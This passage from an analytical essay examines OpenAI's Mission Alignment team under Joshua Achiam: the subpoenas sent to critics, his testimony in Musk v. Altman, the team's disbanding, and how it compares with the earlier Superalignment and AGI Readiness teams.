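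In the same newsletter, a commentary on the paper followed Achiam's essay. Its author, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, went further. She called the uncertainty "itself a source of strategic risk" and introduced the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI can do and what institutions use it for. She also warned that governments that wait for certainty may lose time to competitors who are already learning by doing. Laird took a similar message from the paper, that waiting is too risky for anyone.

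The paper provides some basis for this. It says that existing technology could already reshape security and that the exact timetable matters little for deciding whether to act. But it mostly calls for research, while Baker's commentary is closer to a case for adopting AI quickly, which would suit a company that sells AI.

A serious objection to the paper is that better information could make war more likely. In the example of the two countries, the weaker one might hold back because it doesn't know whether its rival's AI will be decisive. If research showed that the AI would be decisive, the weaker country would have a clear reason to strike.

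Nuclear deterrence also depends partly on an attacker's doubt that a strike would succeed. As *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* explains, an attacker needs to be almost certain of destroying or disabling the other side's weapons, and that certainty is extremely hard to reach even with AI. For example, an attacker could not test a cyberattack on the weapons' command network without risking an accidental nuclear war.

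Pruet and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that better understanding can encourage a country to think it would win a war, and that it is hard to know when revealing a secret capability would be stabilising. Their case for research is still good, because a government might also attack if it wrongly believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, and good evidence could correct that mistake. But rivals may interpret the same evidence differently. AI Prospects' *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another. Research would therefore need to come with agreements or inspections that make each side's intentions easier to judge, and Pruet and colleagues say little about those.

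### The subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

While still head of mission alignment, Achiam publicly criticised how OpenAI treated its critics. On 10 October 2025, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time employees, accused the company of intimidation. According to Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, a sheriff's deputy had served Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI in August as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin said it demanded all his private communications about SB 53, a California bill Encode had worked on. The bill became law that September and requires certain AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state.

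OpenAI had issued the subpoena in its legal fight with Musk. Calvin alleged that the lawsuit was a pretext to frighten critics and imply that Musk was behind them all, and said that Musk did not fund Encode. He also accused OpenAI of trying to weaken the bill. The company had asked California's governor to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the EU's code of practice.

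Other groups had similar complaints. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas. The founder of one, the Midas Project, said OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

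Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had chosen to support Musk in the lawsuit without fully disclosing its funding, that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were working with Encode, and that subpoenas are a normal way to gather information in a lawsuit. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, so it was reasonable to ask about its links to him, but Calvin's messages about a state safety bill are much harder to connect to that question.

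Achiam responded to Calvin the same day, in a personal capacity. He called his post "possibly a risk to my whole career" and said of the subpoenas that "this doesn't seem great". He agreed that Musk was "out to get us", but thought OpenAI could fight him with information that was already public and engage productively on a bill like SB 53. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported that he also considered it legitimate for the company to take part in AI regulation. He worried most that OpenAI could become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", even though its mission gave it a duty to all of humanity.

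The post is the clearest public example of Achiam holding the company to its mission, which was roughly what Altman had appointed him to do. But he wrote for himself, not for his team. He didn't say whether anyone had consulted him about the subpoenas or whether he had objected internally, and there is no sign that OpenAI withdrew any of them because of his post. He probably had little formal say over the company's legal tactics, since he resorted to criticising them on social media even though he thought this put his career at risk. He kept a public role after the post, and later that month he and Kwon explained OpenAI's new governance together at a company event.

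### Testimony in Musk v. Altman

Achiam defended OpenAI in court seven months later. He testified on 13 May 2026, the last day of testimony on whether OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed the company's charitable purpose. In his best-known testimony, he said Musk called him a jackass at Musk's farewell meeting with staff in 2018.

By Achiam's account, Musk told the 50 or 60 people there that Tesla would speed up its AI work and might recruit from the same pool of engineers as OpenAI. Several safety staff asked what would happen if he started a race to AGI. Achiam also told him that a race was an "unsafe proposition", according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Achiam thought people knew so little about AGI that it would be reckless to build it without first making sure it was safe.

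Reporters disagree about how firmly Musk denied the insult. Lopatto and Field reported that he admitted only that he might have said "don't be a jackass". WIRED's *OpenAI Brings Its Ass to Court* reported that he conceded "it's possible" he had used the word about an employee, without meaning to offend.

The trophy also supports Achiam's story. His colleagues Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the rival AI company Anthropic, and David Luan gave him a small golden statue of a donkey's rear end, inscribed "never stop being a jackass for safety". OpenAI's lawyers handed it to the judge but decided not to try to show it to the jury.

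The episode shows that Achiam, barely out of his internship, was willing to challenge a powerful man in front of the whole company. It took less independence than his post about the subpoenas, though, because Musk was leaving and several colleagues shared Achiam's concerns. It happened more than six years before the Mission Alignment team existed, so it cannot show whether the team ever changed a decision at OpenAI. At most, it helps explain why Altman might have considered Achiam a credible choice to lead the team.

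Achiam also broadly supported OpenAI's leaders. He testified that the company was deeply committed to safety and that Altman and Brockman worked extremely hard. This is consistent with his criticism of the subpoenas, since someone can trust a company's intentions and still object to its tactics. But he had a large financial interest in OpenAI. According to WIRED, he said under cross-examination that he had sold at least $10 million of its shares and still owned tens of millions of dollars' worth. His praise is therefore weaker evidence than his criticism, which he made against his own interests.

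The jury took less than two hours to side with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk knew about the plans for a for-profit business and sued too late, a defence that did not depend on what he had called Achiam.

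## How did the team end, and did safety lose by it?

The Mission Alignment team had been gone for at least three months when Achiam praised OpenAI's commitment to safety in court in May 2026. On 11 February, Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team "in recent weeks" and transferred its seven employees to other teams. The exact date is unknown. The reporter disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, but OpenAI confirmed the main facts to TechCrunch.

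Achiam announced his new post as Chief Futurist the same day in OpenAI's policy newsletter. He wrote that he had "most recently" been head of mission alignment and did not mention that the team had closed.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI told TechCrunch that the staff would do similar work elsewhere in the company. It called the change a "routine reorganisation", in the wording of *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026). Panda counts "six or seven" staff and Platformer counts seven. The difference may depend on whether Panda's count includes Achiam.

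Panda noted that OpenAI did not say which teams the employees had joined or whether Achiam would build a new team. OpenAI also did not say who had proposed the change or who would take over the work Altman had appointed Achiam to do.

Without those details, the promise of similar work is hard to assess. A researcher who measures how often a model lies can do that in almost any technical team, and someone who organises gatherings for university staff can also move fairly easily. But someone whose job is to ask whether the whole company is living up to its mission needs access to all of it, which a place in one product team would not provide.

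### The Chief Futurist's office

At an OpenAI event two weeks later, Achiam called his new role "novel and experimental". He planned to study AI's effects on social life, the economy, science and security, and to tell the public honestly what could go wrong or right. He spoke of "this office", but the only colleague he named was Jason Pruet, the physicist who worked with him on the international security paper. He hoped the two of them would publish an essay about every two weeks. At that pace they would have published about ten before Achiam left, though it is unclear how many appeared.

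The post was somewhere between safety and policy. Achiam would look for dangers, as a safety researcher does, but he would write essays and give advice instead of testing OpenAI's models. He also expected to keep joining internal discussions about how the company's technology would affect the world, giving his "two cents" and arguing for the public interest.

Colleagues can easily ignore a futurist's advice, but Achiam had no confirmed power to stop anything in his old job either, so he may have lost little authority. The larger change was in what his job covered. As head of mission alignment, he could reasonably ask any department how its plans served the mission, whereas a futurist mostly studies the world outside the company.

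Two of the three topics Achiam had named as his focus in the old job, international security and philanthropy, continued at least as outreach. The security paper came out just as he changed jobs. In June, *What We Learned at the OpenAI Forum* (Pruet, 2026) described a gathering in San Francisco of leaders from philanthropy, national security, universities and healthcare. Continued work on the third topic, new kinds of risk, is harder to find.

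### Strategic Futures

The closest match for the third topic was a different team, Strategic Futures. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, would lead this new group. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) described the group's subject as the politics of powerful AI rather than the engineering.

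Ball described the team's remit in *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The small team would shape OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risk, recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI), jobs, and relations between AI companies, governments and society. It would draft public proposals, such as ideas for legislation, and work on "internal governance within the lab". Ball expected to work closely with technical staff, lawyers, executives and the Preparedness team, which assesses severe risks from OpenAI's models.

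This remit is much more specific than the single sentence Altman had written for Achiam. In some ways it is also stronger, because it names catastrophic risk and gives the team an explicit role in how OpenAI governs itself. But Ball did not mention the company's culture, or any duty to check whether OpenAI was fulfilling its mission. He also did not present his team as a successor to Mission Alignment, which had closed at least four months earlier.

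The reporting line is different too. Achiam reported to Altman, while Ball reports to Kwon, who publicly defended the subpoenas sent to OpenAI's critics. A similar complaint from Ball's team about the company's conduct would normally go first to Kwon.

Ball has one protection that Achiam apparently lacked. He wrote that nobody at OpenAI would approve or edit what he published in his newsletter, and that he would have turned down the job without this independence. Achiam thought a single critical post might endanger his career. But Ball also warned that he might have to stay silent about lawsuits involving OpenAI, especially if he knew confidential details. The subpoenas were part of a lawsuit, so Ball might not be free to write about the case in which Achiam spoke out.

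The team still existed in November, when OpenAI published *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay by the team's head. It discusses how people can keep control of their institutions as AI becomes more capable, and Ball explained in an author's note that the views were his own. The essay is evidence that Ball can publish on OpenAI's site under his own name, but it doesn't show what his team has done about governance inside the company.

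### Achiam's departure

Ball started work on 6 July 2026. On 7 July, Achiam announced that he was leaving OpenAI after almost nine years, and his last day was 24 July. He had been Chief Futurist for less than six months.

There is no direct evidence that Ball's appointment influenced Achiam's decision to leave, and the appointment had already been public for more than two weeks. The dates could suggest that Ball pushed him out, and their subjects did overlap, since both men were supposed to think about jobs, governments and the long-term effects of AI.

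According to 吕, Achiam wrote that he had no specific reason for leaving and had thought about it for a long time. He believed he could pursue the same mission outside a leading AI company because the world now knew the "secret" of what AI could become. He still thought a peaceful and extremely prosperous future was possible, and he ended his note with a tribute to AGI safety. 吕 reported the next day that OpenAI had not said whether anyone would replace him.

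A friendly farewell is weak evidence that all was well. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and if Achiam still held his large stake, he had a financial reason not to start a scandal. But he had publicly criticised the company while he worked there, so the lack of a complaint means somewhat more from him than from most departing employees.

Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited an unnamed source who said that people saw that summer's departures as a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. The article included Achiam's exit among the departures, but it was mainly about the executives who ran sales and operations, and the source did not single him out.

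Little is known about what Achiam has done since. His interview with Jaffee came out in August, and he is not known to have announced a new employer.

### Superalignment and AGI Readiness

OpenAI had already dissolved Brundage's AGI Readiness team and the Superalignment team, which was formed in July 2023 to work out how to control AI smarter than people. Both teams could also claim to guard the company's purpose.

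| | Superalignment | AGI Readiness | Mission Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Technical research on controlling AI smarter than people | Advice to executives and the board, and policy research | Keeping the company, its staff and the public focused on the mission |
| **Size and resources** | Needed a great deal of computing power, and one leader said it was short of it | Had its own economic research group until shortly before the end | Six or seven people, with no known budget |
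| **End** | May 2024 | October 2024 | Early 2026 |
| **What happened to the leaders** | Both left OpenAI, and one criticised it sharply | Resigned to work independently | Stayed for about five more months in a new post |
| **What happened to the work** | Moved into OpenAI's research teams | Split between other teams, including Mission Alignment | Moved to teams that OpenAI did not name |

The end of Superalignment is the clearest case of a conflict over safety. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, wrote as he left that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). He also complained that OpenAI had not put enough computing power into learning how to control AI much smarter than people. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was willing to delay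 releases over safety concerns.

AGI Readiness ended much more quietly. Brundage left because he wanted more freedom to publish and thought he would be less biased outside the industry. He had already told the executives and the board where he saw gaps. He still encouraged many people to work at OpenAI, and hoped it would invest more in safety culture. But his teams had a substantial record. They started the company's external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its release. They also led the work on the first several system cards, the reports that describe a model's risks and how OpenAI tested it.

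Mission Alignment left no comparable public record, and no member is known to have protested when it closed. By these measures, its end was the least alarming of the three. But it looks worse as part of a sequence, because some of Brundage's projects had gone to Achiam in late 2024. When OpenAI broke up Mission Alignment, any that survived had to move for the second time in about 16 months, and nobody has said where they went. A project can survive one move if the people who understand it go with it, but each further move makes it easier for the project to lapse without anyone deciding to end it.

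### The case that safety lost

Critics can argue that in less than two years OpenAI dissolved three groups that might have held it to its purpose. This argument applies even if Mission Alignment did no technical research. A company preparing to sell shares has many departments that succeed by raising revenue. A few people who can reach the chief executive, and whose job is to ask whether the company still serves humanity, cost very little and press for something other than revenue.

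If an employee on Mission Alignment thought a planned deal would give one government too much control over advanced AI, she could have taken her worry to Achiam, who reported to Altman. After a transfer to the team negotiating the deal, she would have to take it to a manager who wants the deal to succeed. She could still speak up, but that would no longer be her job. Axios reported a general form of this argument in 2024, when critics of such reorganisations said that a dedicated team is the best way to get safety work resources and a place in decision-making.

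Some published versions of the argument are overstated. Panda described Mission Alignment as if it were the technical Alignment team, and counted its end as the second time OpenAI had disbanded a core safety unit. 吕 listed Achiam as part of a long exodus of people responsible for technical safety and alignment, but also listed Mira Murati, who ran technology for the whole company.

More safety staff left later in 2026. Axios reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July, and that the departures of Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had become public by mid-August. In October, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported that OpenAI accused three researchers of mishandling sensitive information, while they accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety.

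None of this shows that disbanding the team caused anyone to leave. Fortune (2026) listed leaders of OpenAI's video, science and business products who left between April and June, so senior people were leaving many parts of the company. The dismissals are more relevant to the critics' broader worry, because the three researchers said they feared that communications about their firing had discouraged open disagreement. But OpenAI denies that it fired them for speaking out, and the dispute arose eight months after the news about Mission Alignment.

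### The case that little changed

OpenAI's defenders can point out that the company closed a team of six or seven people who, by its own account, mainly explained the mission. The technical Alignment team and the board's Safety and Security Committee both continued. Achiam kept a senior title, gained a colleague with long experience in national security, and could speak through the company's newsletter and events. OpenAI would probably not have given him a job that consisted largely of talking about what could go wrong if it had wanted to silence him.

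There is also a respectable argument for spreading such people across the company. Axios reported that Google and Meta had dispersed safety and responsibility staff in their own reorganisations, and that the companies all saw a benefit in doing this work throughout the business instead of in a separate group. An engineer who sits with a product team can catch a problem while it is still easy to fix, and the rest of the team cannot assume that safety is someone else's job. The argument is quite strong for culture, since seven people could hardly maintain it for a company of thousands.

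It is much weaker for judging the company as a whole. Every product team can make its own product safer, but none is responsible for asking whether OpenAI should lobby against a particular law or subpoena a small charity. The board has legal duties to the mission, but its members do not work inside the company every day. Ball's team may fill some of the gap through its role in internal governance, although it started months later and has a narrower brief.

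The defenders are therefore probably right that technical safety research lost little or nothing when the team closed. But the critics have the better argument about accountability, because OpenAI gave up a senior post whose holder answered to Altman for the mission, and did not name a replacement. How much that mattered depends on whether Achiam's team had ever used its position.

OpenAI could settle much of this by answering a few factual questions. The promise of similar work was sincere if most of the team's members now work on governance and can still reach senior executives, but it was not worth much if they went to marketing or product development. It would also help to know whether the team ever changed a decision, what became of Brundage's projects, and who now has the job of telling Altman when the company is drifting from its mission. If Achiam asked to swap management for research,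 the disbanding looks like an ordinary career move, but if Altman closed the team over Achiam's objections, it looks much more like a company removing a critic.
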